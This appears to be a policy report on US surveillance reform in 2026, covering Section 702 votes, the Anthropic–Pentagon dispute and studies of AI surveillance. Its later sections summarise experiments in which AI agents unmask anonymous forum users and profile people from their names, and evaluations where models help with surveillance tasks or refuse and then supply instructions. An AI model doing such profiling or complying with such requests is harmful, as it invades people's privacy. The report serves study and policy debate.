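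The members who had changed their positions gave other reasons. Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, had supported the 2024 renewal without a warrant requirement because he trusted the Biden administration to carry out RISAA's reforms. In 2026 he led the opposition, arguing that Trump had removed the officials who were supposed to check for abuses. He accused the FBI director, Kash Patel, of having agents search FBI databases for damaging information about a reporter. Jordan moved from opposition to support, citing the fall in improper searches.

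Himes voted for the three-year bill, but earlier in April he had proposed a court process that the FBI would have to follow before reading the results of a search for an American. Reformers had long wanted something similar. He cited the Trump administration's abuses elsewhere as his reason for the proposal, although he said he had seen no evidence that it was misusing Section 702.

A floor debate is imperfect evidence of why members vote as they do. A member worried about AI might still talk about Patel, because voters know who he is. The bill also dealt with searches rather than data purchases, and the case for worrying about AI is stronger for purchases. ARI and its allies said in their June letter that members of both parties were alarmed about AI and surveillance. They cited two news articles, one with a headline about warrants and the other with a headline about Pulte. A member who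 had opposed a warrant rule and then supported one because of what AI can now do would be better evidence, but no speaker in the April debate fits that description.

### When one more vote matters

The 212–212 tie looks like the perfect case for bringing in another group, since any organization that could have persuaded one opponent would have had a large effect. The other votes were much less close:

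| Vote | Result | Members who would have had to switch to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant amendment, April 2024 | 212–212, failed | 1 |
| Five-year renewal, April 17, 2026 | 200–220, failed | 11 |
| 18-month renewal, April 17, 2026 | 197–228, failed | 16 |
| Three-year renewal, April 29, 2026 | 235–191, passed | 22 |
| Senate motion to start debate, June 5, 2026 | 47–52, failed | 3, if a simple majority was enough |
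| Extension to July 2, June 11, 2026 | 198–218, failed | 80 |

The June 11 number is so high because House leaders brought up the bill under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. With 416 members voting, the bill needed 278 votes, and it would still have been 61 short if all 19 Republican opponents had switched sides. A newcomer that moved ten members in either direction would not have changed the result.

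Nobody knew beforehand that the 2024 amendment would tie. Suppose 424 members were going to vote, and the amendment was equally likely to get any number of yes votes from 202 to 222. Persuading one opponent would change the result only if the vote would otherwise have tied at 212, a chance of 1 in 21. If a newcomer had a 10% chance of persuading an opponent whom no other group could persuade, it would have had about a 0.5% chance of getting the amendment passed. That might still be worth a few weeks of a lobbyist's time, because a warrant rule matters so much to the campaigners.

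The 10% is the difficult part of this calculation, because Demand Progress, the ACLU and many others were already lobbying the House. If EPIC could have persuaded the same member, a frontier-risk group's chance of making a difference would be close to zero, even in a tied vote. Such a group therefore needs to reach people the established groups can't, perhaps because those people distrust the ACLU or pay more attention to AI than to civil liberties.

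Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the kind of member a frontier-risk group might try to persuade. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the House's task force on AI in 2024. On April 29, 2026, Lieu voted against the three-year renewal of Section 702 and Obernolte voted for it. Two votes show very little about AI experts in general. But Obernolte already understands the technology and has heard the usual privacy arguments, so he is a reasonable person to show what AI can do with Americans' data, if such a demonstration could change any supporter's mind.

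A tied vote can also make a victory seem closer than it was. Party leaders watch the count and sometimes ask reluctant members to change their votes. On April 29, six members changed theirs before the result was final, four of them to yes. Opponents of the 2024 amendment may have had a few members ready to switch if necessary. Even if the amendment had passed the House, its supporters would have needed to keep it in the final law.

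According to the Brennan Center, Republican leaders refused to allow any votes on reforms in 2026, so the House never had another vote like the one it tied on in 2024. Reformers could vote against a renewal, but they could not add a warrant requirement to it. For a newcomer, persuading the Speaker or a committee chairman to allow a vote would have been far more useful than persuading one ordinary member. Jordan was the obvious chairman to try, since he had supported a warrant requirement only months before.

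### The defense bill and the next Congress

Supporters of the plan to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill saw it as more urgent after Democrats won control of the House and Senate in November. Himes, who is likely to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to finish the renewal before the new Congress takes office in January because he expected "a very different 702" otherwise, Baratta reported. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

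The established groups led the opposition to this plan as well. In their November 12 letter, EFF and more than 25 other organizations objected to adding Section 702 to the defense bill during final negotiations, without a proper debate and vote. Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2026) made the same case in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* and also opposed attaching Section 702 to a government funding bill. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed the contents of the final defense bill as an open question.

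A newcomer can make little difference while the renewal is part of the defense bill. A small group of negotiators settles the final text, and other members must then accept or reject the whole bill. Few will vote against military pay because of Section 702, even if they dislike backdoor searches.

The opportunity is better if renewal slips into 2027. Many members of the new Congress will never have voted on a warrant rule, and the established groups won't have spent years lobbying them. Encode or ARI could reach some of them first. But the election may also have produced a comfortable majority for reform, and a warrant rule would then pass without either group's help.

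## Case history: Anthropic, the Pentagon and domestic surveillance

While Congress was debating Section 702, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to drop its contract's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon named it a supply-chain risk. This dispute was entirely about AI, which had hardly come up in the House debate on Section 702. If frontier-risk groups have special expertise to offer a surveillance campaign, it should have been useful here.

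### How the dispute began

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, because it did not believe Claude was safe for the uses they prohibited.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude endangered the military and the second that the military needed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to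 stop using the company's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Much of the disagreement about surveillance is over the word "lawful". JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported a Pentagon official's reply that the military issues only lawful orders. But the data broker loophole makes it lawful to buy Americans' location records in bulk. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the Pentagon could have Claude sort through those records. Anthropic's limit was meant to exclude some surveillance that the law allows, although the civil liberties group Restore The Fourth has criticized the company's reading of surveillance law.

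### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had used two different statutes against it.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute the Pentagon used | A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: temporary order for Anthropic | April 8: no pause in the designation |
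| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic won | September 25: Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government's appeal of the March order, on hold in the spring and still open in October | Anthropic's October 13 request for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim". She canceled the designation under the procurement law, Hegseth's order to contractors, and other agencies' measures against the company. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, the government technology site MeriTalk reported.

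A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act and rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic requested a rehearing, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

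The government's case does not require Anthropic to be disloyal. The Pentagon relies on the company for regular updates to Claude, which has built-in safeguards against uses that Anthropic considers harmful, and the two had already disagreed about whether the existing policy permitted certain military operations. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 gave these as reasons not to make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. After the August ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a critical supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps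 control over lawful military uses.

Critics answer that a customer who distrusts a supplier can buy from someone else, but distrust does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to drop Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. He also publicly attacked the company's "ideological whims." According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be odd if the company were a real security threat.

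The Pentagon's argument is a reasonable basis for ending its own use of Claude, but a poor one for trying to cut Anthropic off from every contractor. The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to, because the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure that let contractors keep using Claude on other work. The courts do disagree about whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech.

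### Who came to Anthropic's defense

In the main round of briefs at the D.C. Circuit in April, outsiders filed 15 supporting Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supporting the government, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 15 came from groups as different as 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, former secretaries of the armed services and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation.

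The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) wrote the brief that dealt most directly with surveillance. It accompanies the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The two groups argued that Anthropic was speaking about a matter of great public concern, because AI makes bulk data much more dangerous and American law does little to protect people from it. For example, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps purchased location data from American phones in its own database, which its staff can search with only internal approval. The National Security Agency and other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

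The ACLU and CDT also explained how AI makes purchased data more useful for surveillance. A dataset may show the movements of thousands of phones without identifying their owners. AI can match the phones to names faster than a person could, then add web browsing, social media posts and other records. Work that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months would take moments.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech, filed a second brief with EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. They first filed in San Francisco on March 9, the day Anthropic sued. In the version filed in June, FIRE (2026) and its allies argued that Claude's safeguards are themselves a form of expression, so the government can't force Anthropic to remove them any more than it could tell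 a newspaper what to print. They also argued that the designation was open retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

Lin agreed with the brief about retaliation, but Anthropic had made that argument itself. She left open whether a company's choices about how its technology is used are protected speech, according to EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026). The brief's more original argument therefore did not decide the case, though it may matter on appeal.

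FIRE and its allies also cited Simon Lermen's experiment on identifying the people behind anonymous accounts in their June 17 filing, one day before ARI used it in its letters to Congress. ARI's use of the experiment looks less distinctive than it would from the Section 702 letters alone, because EFF was already presenting the same evidence to a federal judge.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed on March 9 in support of Anthropic, acting in their personal capacities. Their support carried some weight because their employers compete with Anthropic and could gain from its exclusion. Microsoft asked the San Francisco court for a temporary order against the government's measures. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, backed Anthropic in both courts. Technology companies had an interest in the outcome because the Pentagon could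 use the same power against any of them.

Five human rights and technology groups filed a brief in June that backed neither side. Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026) lists them as Access Now, the Abolitionist Law Center, the Center for Constitutional Rights, Tech Justice Law and the Dutch research center SOMO. Some of them had filed a similar brief in March. Access Now's Michael De Dora said then that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gets to define for itself the lawful use of AI in targeting, and that both must obey the laws of war, according to the Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights, Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court* (2026).

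This usefully corrected the other briefs, because a group that defends Anthropic's right to set limits can easily start treating those limits as good enough. But these groups focused mainly on civilians in war, so they added less on domestic surveillance than the ACLU and CDT did.

### Where the frontier-risk groups were

None of the 15 briefs came from FLI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI or ARI, and none of the four had filed any other brief at the D.C. Circuit by late August. The nearest equivalent was a brief from the Foundation for American Innovation and others, including the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, and Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Fathom comes closest to being a frontier-risk group, but it has not joined the surveillance campaigns.

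The four groups also don't appear in the San Francisco docket up to March 16. The Clearinghouse's copy ends on that date, before outside groups filed again in June, so it doesn't rule out a later brief from any of the four.

Filing an amicus brief would not have been hard. Judge Lin's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let anyone file a brief on the temporary order without asking permission, though it gave only a day's notice. Groups had two weeks to prepare for the April round in Washington and longer for the June round. Encode had already filed an amicus brief in another case, so it knew how.

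Staying out may still have been sensible. A sixteenth brief repeating the free-speech argument would have added very little, and Encode's lawyers probably had more useful work to do on AI legislation.

A technical brief might have been different, because on April 8 the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect the way its models work before or after it delivers them. This is a factual question about AI, and the judges' later remarks about unpredictable models suggest that they cared about the answer. Few of the outside filers had the expertise to help. The employees of OpenAI and Google did, but their April brief has 3,282 words, exactly as many as their March one, so they probably refiled it without addressing the new question.

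An honest answer from a frontier-risk group might not have helped Anthropic, though. These groups often warn that nobody can fully predict or control advanced AI, and Katsas gave unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. A group could have replied that every company's models have this problem, so it is no reason to single out Anthropic. Digital-rights lawyers would have found it harder to make that reply with authority. This is the clearest example of a contribution that frontier-risk groups could have made to the litigation and that nobody else was obviously going to make.

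The Alliance for Secure AI instead sent Congress a letter about the dispute, co-signed by Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government ethics, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organization. Congress was a sensible choice because only it can close the data broker loophole for every agency and every AI company. The mix of signers could also help reach members who would ignore the ACLU.

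But such a mix was not rare. EFF had joined Cato and Chamber of Progress on the first day of the lawsuit. Congress was also hearing about the dispute from others. FIRE and its allies cited a March 5 letter that national security, business, civil society and technology leaders sent to the heads of the armed services committees. The Alliance's letter would count for more if a congressional office had acted on it, or if Young Americans for Liberty had joined only because the Alliance asked.

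FLI and Encode took part less directly. They signed the March 19 letter on Section 702, in which an established coalition cited the dispute as a reason to close the loophole.

### Refusal, inside knowledge and advocacy

Anthropic could resist the Pentagon by refusing to sell to it, which no nonprofit can do. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit quoted a trade publication's estimate that Anthropic had given up $200 million. That is nearly eight times EFF's annual spending.

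Frontier-risk groups have at best an indirect claim to credit for Anthropic's refusal, because sharing some of the company's concerns is not enough to earn it. Hegseth complained about the company's "effective altruism", the movement to which many donors to frontier-risk groups also belong. The movement's ideas about AI risk may have made Anthropic's leaders more willing to set limits. If so, the influence came through the company's own culture, and a grant to a surveillance campaign would not reproduce it.

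A company's refusal also depends on its interests. The D.C. Circuit noted evidence that Anthropic had benefited from the dispute, including Amodei's statement to employees that its app had risen to second place in the App Store, but Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. It had dropped most of its other restrictions during the same negotiations and could drop these two later. EFF responded to the August ruling by saying that people's privacy should not depend on private talks between an AI company and the military.

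Employees can supply knowledge that outsiders lack, such as what a model can do with personal data and what a company has promised a government customer. A digital-rights organization can hire technologists, as EFF does, but those technologists will not have seen an unreleased model or a confidential contract. The brief from OpenAI and Google employees was useful without much of this knowledge, because much of its value came from who signed it.

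Employees may have more influence by objecting inside their own companies. OpenAI and Google are the companies that would replace Anthropic, and good AI researchers are hard to replace. Frontier-risk groups could give these employees legal advice or support laws that protect them when they speak up. Encode has worked on one such law, California's SB 53, but its protections concern catastrophic risks, so an employee who disclosed a surveillance contract would probably not be covered. Working to extend those protections to surveillance would suit Encode's experience better than filing another brief.

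Digital-rights organizations supplied the nonprofit advocacy without visible help from frontier-risk groups. They explained the surveillance law, made the free-speech argument and described what AI adds to bulk data. The ACLU also used its announcement of the brief to promote the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, the bill to close the data broker loophole. It's hard to say how much the advocacy affected the judges, because Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other with much the same groups supporting it.

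### What the refusal changed

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the military still had a supplier of advanced AI. Anthropic's refusal could have prevented surveillance only if the Pentagon would have used Claude for it and could not have done the same work with another model.

Suppose three other companies could supply a suitable model, and each independently has an even chance of refusing. Anthropic's refusal would then stop the surveillance only one time in eight, when all three others also refused. Otherwise the Pentagon would buy from one of them. The real chance is probably lower, since OpenAI has already made an agreement and companies have now seen what can happen to those that refuse. A law against buying the data would apply whichever model the Pentagon used.

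The effect of Anthropic's refusal depends largely on the terms of OpenAI's agreement and how strictly OpenAI enforces them. If the agreement allows every lawful use, the Pentagon has obtained from OpenAI what Anthropic refused. If it contains real limits on domestic surveillance, Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get them, because the Pentagon had fewer suppliers left and the public was watching. Those limits would still last only as long as the contract.

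The refusal may at least have caused some delay, because the Pentagon had to replace Claude in its systems and allowed up to 180 days to remove it. A delay of that length would have had some value if Congress had used it to close the loophole, but Congress did not.

Anthropic's refusal did more for publicity. The ACLU and EFF had warned for years about what the government could do with purchased data, and the dispute provided a concrete example, with a named company, a named official, a deadline and a demand from the government itself. Campaigners and a member of Congress soon used the example in the Section 702 fight. A nonprofit could hardly have created this attention on its own. The value of that attention for surveillance reform is less certain, because much of the coverage was about whether the government had treated Anthropic fairly.

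The legal effect is mixed and could still change. If Lin's ruling survives, a company that criticizes the government's plans for AI will have a precedent against retaliation. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon will have broad power to exclude a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the next company may decide not to refuse. Neither ruling limits what the Pentagon may buy from data brokers or how it may analyze the data. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the military could still use another company's AI for the same work.

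## Technical experiments: what AI researchers know about AI surveillance

The ACLU and CDT told the D.C. Circuit that AI could do the work of dozens of analysts in moments. Researchers can test such claims by giving a model personal data and measuring what it infers. Frontier-risk groups seem well placed to contribute this kind of research.

### Finding the person behind an account

Researchers could identify people in "anonymous" data long before language models existed. In 2008 two computer scientists matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. In 2013 another team found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. These methods needed structured data, such as tables of ratings or locations. Ordinary online posts were safer because a person had to read them and follow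 up the clues.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models remove that protection. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a model summarize each person's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as web search. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

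The researchers also tried the agent on people whose identities they did not know. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They could not be certain, because nobody had published the scientists' identities.

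A larger test started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers set the system to guess only when it was likely to be right 99% of the time, and it found 45.1% of the people. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Letting the model reason for longer raised the result from 36.0% to 45.1%, so newer models would probably do better.

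The people in these tests were probably easier to identify than most, because someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't trying hard to stay anonymous. In a harder test, the researchers matched Reddit users only by their opinions about films, and people who had written more were much easier to identify. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

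The main tests also guaranteed that the right person was somewhere in the pool. An agency searching for the owners of anonymous accounts would not have that guarantee, which matters because of this formula from the paper:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct, and π is the share of accounts whose owners are in the pool. Among those accounts, T is the share the system identifies correctly and M is the share it identifies wrongly. Among the other accounts, F is the share for which it names somebody anyway.

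Suppose that T is 50% and that M and F are both 1%. If every owner is in the pool, 98% of the identifications are correct. If only one owner in 100 is in the pool, 33% are correct, so the agency will usually suspect the wrong person. The agency could accept only matches with higher confidence, but it would then identify fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one owner in 10,000 were in the pool, their system could keep 90% of its identifications correct but would identify only about 9% of the owners who were there.

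### Building a profile from a name

An agency often knows a person's name and wants to learn more about them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an AI agent to do this and tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part (*Profiling for Pennies*, 2026). The agent started with each person's name and main employer and searched public sources. Human experts did the same task for comparison.

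| | Facts found per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

The agent found far more than the experts did, for less than $3 per person, but it also made mistakes that the experts did not. With GPT-4.1, each profile contained about 21 wrong or unsupported entries, more than the total number of facts the experts found.

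An AI agent could save a government years of expert work in profiling a large group of people. FBI agents, for example, searched Section 702 data for 19,000 campaign donors. An expert who spent 18 minutes on each donor would need nearly three years of full-time work to profile them all from public sources. The AI agent could do it for $57,000, or $3 per donor. Most donors' profiles would be less detailed than those in the experiment, because academics publish much more about themselves than other people do. Chen and colleagues chose academics partly for that reason, to see how much an agent could find in the worst case.

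Models can also infer facts that a person never stated. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) inferred traits such as age, income and occupation from people's posts. Their system succeeded 86.7% of the time on posts by invented people and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit comments. The PANDORA figure is more useful, since invented people's posts may contain more obvious hints. The system also cited its evidence for over 98% of its inferences. People could use such a tool to decide which of their posts to delete, and an analyst could use it to check an inference before acting on it. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) used invented profiles with both images and text, and found that models were faster and more accurate than people.

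None of these experiments used the location or browsing records that agencies buy from data brokers. The 2013 study suggests that location records were easy to link to individuals before language models existed. AI probably adds the ability to combine those records with other data for very large numbers of people. None of the experiments directly measured this danger, which is the one most relevant to the data broker loophole.

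### Do the models refuse?

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests. If refusals were reliable, they could make surveillance harder even where the law allows it.

In March 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, tested five AI models for *The Dictatorship Eval* on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, including requests to help build mass surveillance systems. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with about half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

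By contrast, all five models nearly always complied when Hall asked for routine changes to software that already had an authoritarian purpose. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. These requests are closer to how an agency would use AI, since its programmers would mostly ask for bug fixes and faster searches.

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found many more failures on direct requests. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance tasks (60%). One task was to specify a hidden audio surveillance network for apartments.

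The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hall's requests were openly authoritarian, while some of Hussain's could have come from an ordinary engineer, such as one for a face recognition system that uses several cameras. Hussain used ChatGPT's public website, which may not behave like the version Hall tested. Hall had AI models grade the answers, whereas Hussain's team read every answer and noticed that ChatGPT sometimes declined a request and then supplied instructions anyway.

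Whether a model refuses can also depend on the product around it. Google's Deep Research tool, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused to profile any of the 30 scientists in Chen's experiment. The same model refused about 3% of the time when it ran inside the researchers' own agent.

A high refusal rate may not protect anyone from surveillance. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than an identical request about another country. Those refusals followed the Chinese government's priorities. The models that refused most often were also not the hardest to bypass.

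None of these researchers could test a model that a company had adapted for the Pentagon, and Hall acknowledges that his results don't show what someone with special access could make a model do. Still, if models can't recognize a surveillance system while working on it, their refusals are a poor substitute for a law against buying the data. These tests therefore support the law that digital-rights organizations were already asking for.

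### Who did the research, and who used it

Most of the research came from universities. Chen and colleagues work at Zhejiang University and Chongqing University, Khan and colleagues at RMIT University in Melbourne, and Hussain at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Simon Lermen is affiliated with MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the advisers on the experiment, works at Anthropic. But ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, directed the project and ran the main experiments. None of these studies came from FLI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI or ARI.

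The AI safety field therefore deserves some credit for the best-known experiment, but the frontier-risk groups in the surveillance campaigns deserve none. Those groups may have helped in less visible ways, for instance by explaining the results to congressional staff.

The researchers publicized the findings themselves. Joshua Swanson, one of Lermen's co-authors, told the Substack writer wjamesau that raising awareness was a major reason for publishing. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, one of the researchers called the capability a "large scale invasion of privacy." Schneier (2026) shared the results on his security blog in March, in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*.

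In June, EFF and its allies brought the experiment to the courts, and ARI brought it to Congress. In July, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, written by a Brennan Center author and published in Just Security, used similar findings to explain why AI makes purchased data more revealing. Older tools linked records that shared a name or phone number, but a language model can identify someone from what they wrote and how they wrote it.

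Other campaigners could have used this evidence but did not. On March 24, the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) sent Congress a letter on behalf of the attorneys general of 17 states, saying that AI was making it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The letter supports this point with a 2018 newspaper investigation and a 2017 law review article, both of which predate today's language models. The Lermen experiment had come out the month before the letter. The March 19 letter that Demand Progress helped organize relied on news reports and a poll, and any of its three frontier-risk signers could have suggested adding the experiment.

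That contribution would have required few resources, though it was probably small. The attorneys general were supporting the Government Surveillance Reform Act, but members of Congress had introduced an earlier version in 2023, so the experiment did not inspire the bill. Lawmakers also had evidence of what agencies were doing. In a Senate speech on April 16, recorded in the Congressional Record (2026), a supporter of closing the loophole cited the FBI director's confirmation that the bureau buys Americans' location data. Many senators probably find an admission like that more persuasive than a test on Hacker News users.

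### What the established groups already know about AI

On June 4, Guariglia (2026) testified for EFF at a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity. He explained frontier models and AI agents in plain language and described two dangers of using AI for government surveillance. One is that AI can combine scattered data to reveal intimate details about a person. A model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to its website, responses to its social media posts and the location of the person's phone during services. The other is that officials may approve an AI system's conclusions without checking them, while secrecy hides the mistakes from everyone else.

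Guariglia accurately and clearly explained agents, AI coding tools and software vulnerabilities as well as surveillance. Congress did not need a frontier-risk group to explain the basic technology. But his mosque example was hypothetical, and a measured error rate would have strengthened his warning about unchecked conclusions. He could have used the GPT-4.1 results from Chen's experiment, published the month before.

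He also told the committee that limits on which models companies may release are neither appropriate nor necessary. Many people who worry about frontier risk want governments to be able to impose such limits. EFF and a frontier-risk group can still work together on the data broker loophole, but they could easily oppose each other at the next hearing on AI.

The legal analysis in Just Security shows a different kind of expertise. In Chatrie v. United States, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court extended the protection it had given phone location records in Carpenter to shorter periods of tracking. A 2024 government policy on data that agencies buy calls for extra protection of "sensitive" records, but it lets each agency decide what is sensitive and does not list location tracking as an example. Finding such gaps requires reading the policy closely and knowing how agencies interpret similar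 rules.

The Just Security author also acknowledged AI's limits, citing a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. So lawyers at established groups can find and use technical research, at least after someone has done it. Americans for Responsible Innovation published its own explanation of backdoor searches and the data broker loophole, two subjects the Brennan Center and EPIC had already covered thoroughly.

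### When AI experts misjudge surveillance law

The digital-rights side has also pointed to a possible gap in the AI side's knowledge. While Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude on purchased data, it was reportedly willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. The civil liberties group Restore The Fourth's *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's staff might not realize how much of this material concerns Americans. Surveillance under Section 702 of FISA has around 300,000 foreign targets, and agencies also collect the messages of millions of Americans who were in touch with them.

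The misunderstanding is easy to make because the government classifies a surveillance program by its targets. According to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, the government does not consider these programs "mass domestic surveillance" because they do not target Americans. A contract that bans domestic mass surveillance could therefore still allow an AI system to read Americans' messages in bulk.

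Restore The Fourth also noticed that AI might let the FBI avoid the warrant rule. An FBI agent who searches for an American by name has to record the search and justify it. With AI, the agent could instead ask for every message that probably concerns terrorism. Because that request contains no names, it might not count as a search for an American, even if most of the results are about Americans. The group wants Congress to count each time an AI system takes in an American's message as a separate search that requires a warrant.

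That rule might be too broad to work. An agency often can't tell which messages involve Americans until it analyzes them, so the rule could effectively ban using AI on the database. Congress could instead require a warrant before the system shows an agent an American's message or a summary of it. But then AI could sort and score everyone's messages without a judge's approval. To choose between these rules, lawmakers need to know how FISA works and how an AI system processes a database. A surveillance lawyer and an AI specialist could compare the rules much better together than either could alone.

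Anthropic could be defended in several ways. The company may have understood the law and accepted that gathering foreign intelligence would mean collecting some Americans' messages. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, says that Anthropic still supports the use of its models for foreign intelligence. *Claude and the Constitution*, written by former government officials for Just Security, describes Section 702 as historically indispensable to national security. Someone who shares that view could consistently accept Section 702 and reject the analysis of purchased data. A writer for Lawfare points out that "mass surveillance" has no fixed meaning in American law, so Anthropic could define its limit as it chose. And if Himes was right that the Section 702 program does not use AI to analyze what it collects, the danger has yet to arise.

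These replies make ignorance less likely, but Anthropic's public argument still has a weakness. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. This is a fair description of the data broker loophole, but it fits Section 702 much less well, because Congress has repeatedly renewed that law knowing that the government uses it to collect Americans' messages.

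Anthropic is a company, so its position is weak evidence of what Encode or FLI understands. But it shows that people can know a great deal about AI and still need a surveillance lawyer before deciding which limits to defend.

### Which skills are scarce

| Skill | Who has shown it | Scarce in surveillance campaigns? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do with personal data | Mostly university researchers | Yes |
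| Forecasting what future models will be able to do | Lermen and colleagues, to a limited extent | Yes |
| Inside knowledge of AI companies | Current and former employees | Yes |
| Explaining AI to lawmakers | EFF, ARI, the Brennan Center | No |
| Surveillance law | The Brennan Center, EPIC, Restore The Fourth | No |
| Litigation | The ACLU, EFF | No |

Established groups' deepest expertise is in surveillance law. In January, Goitein (2026) testified for the Brennan Center and traced Section 702 back to the spying scandals that led Congress to pass FISA in 1978. A frontier-risk group would need years to build comparable expertise and would gain little from it.

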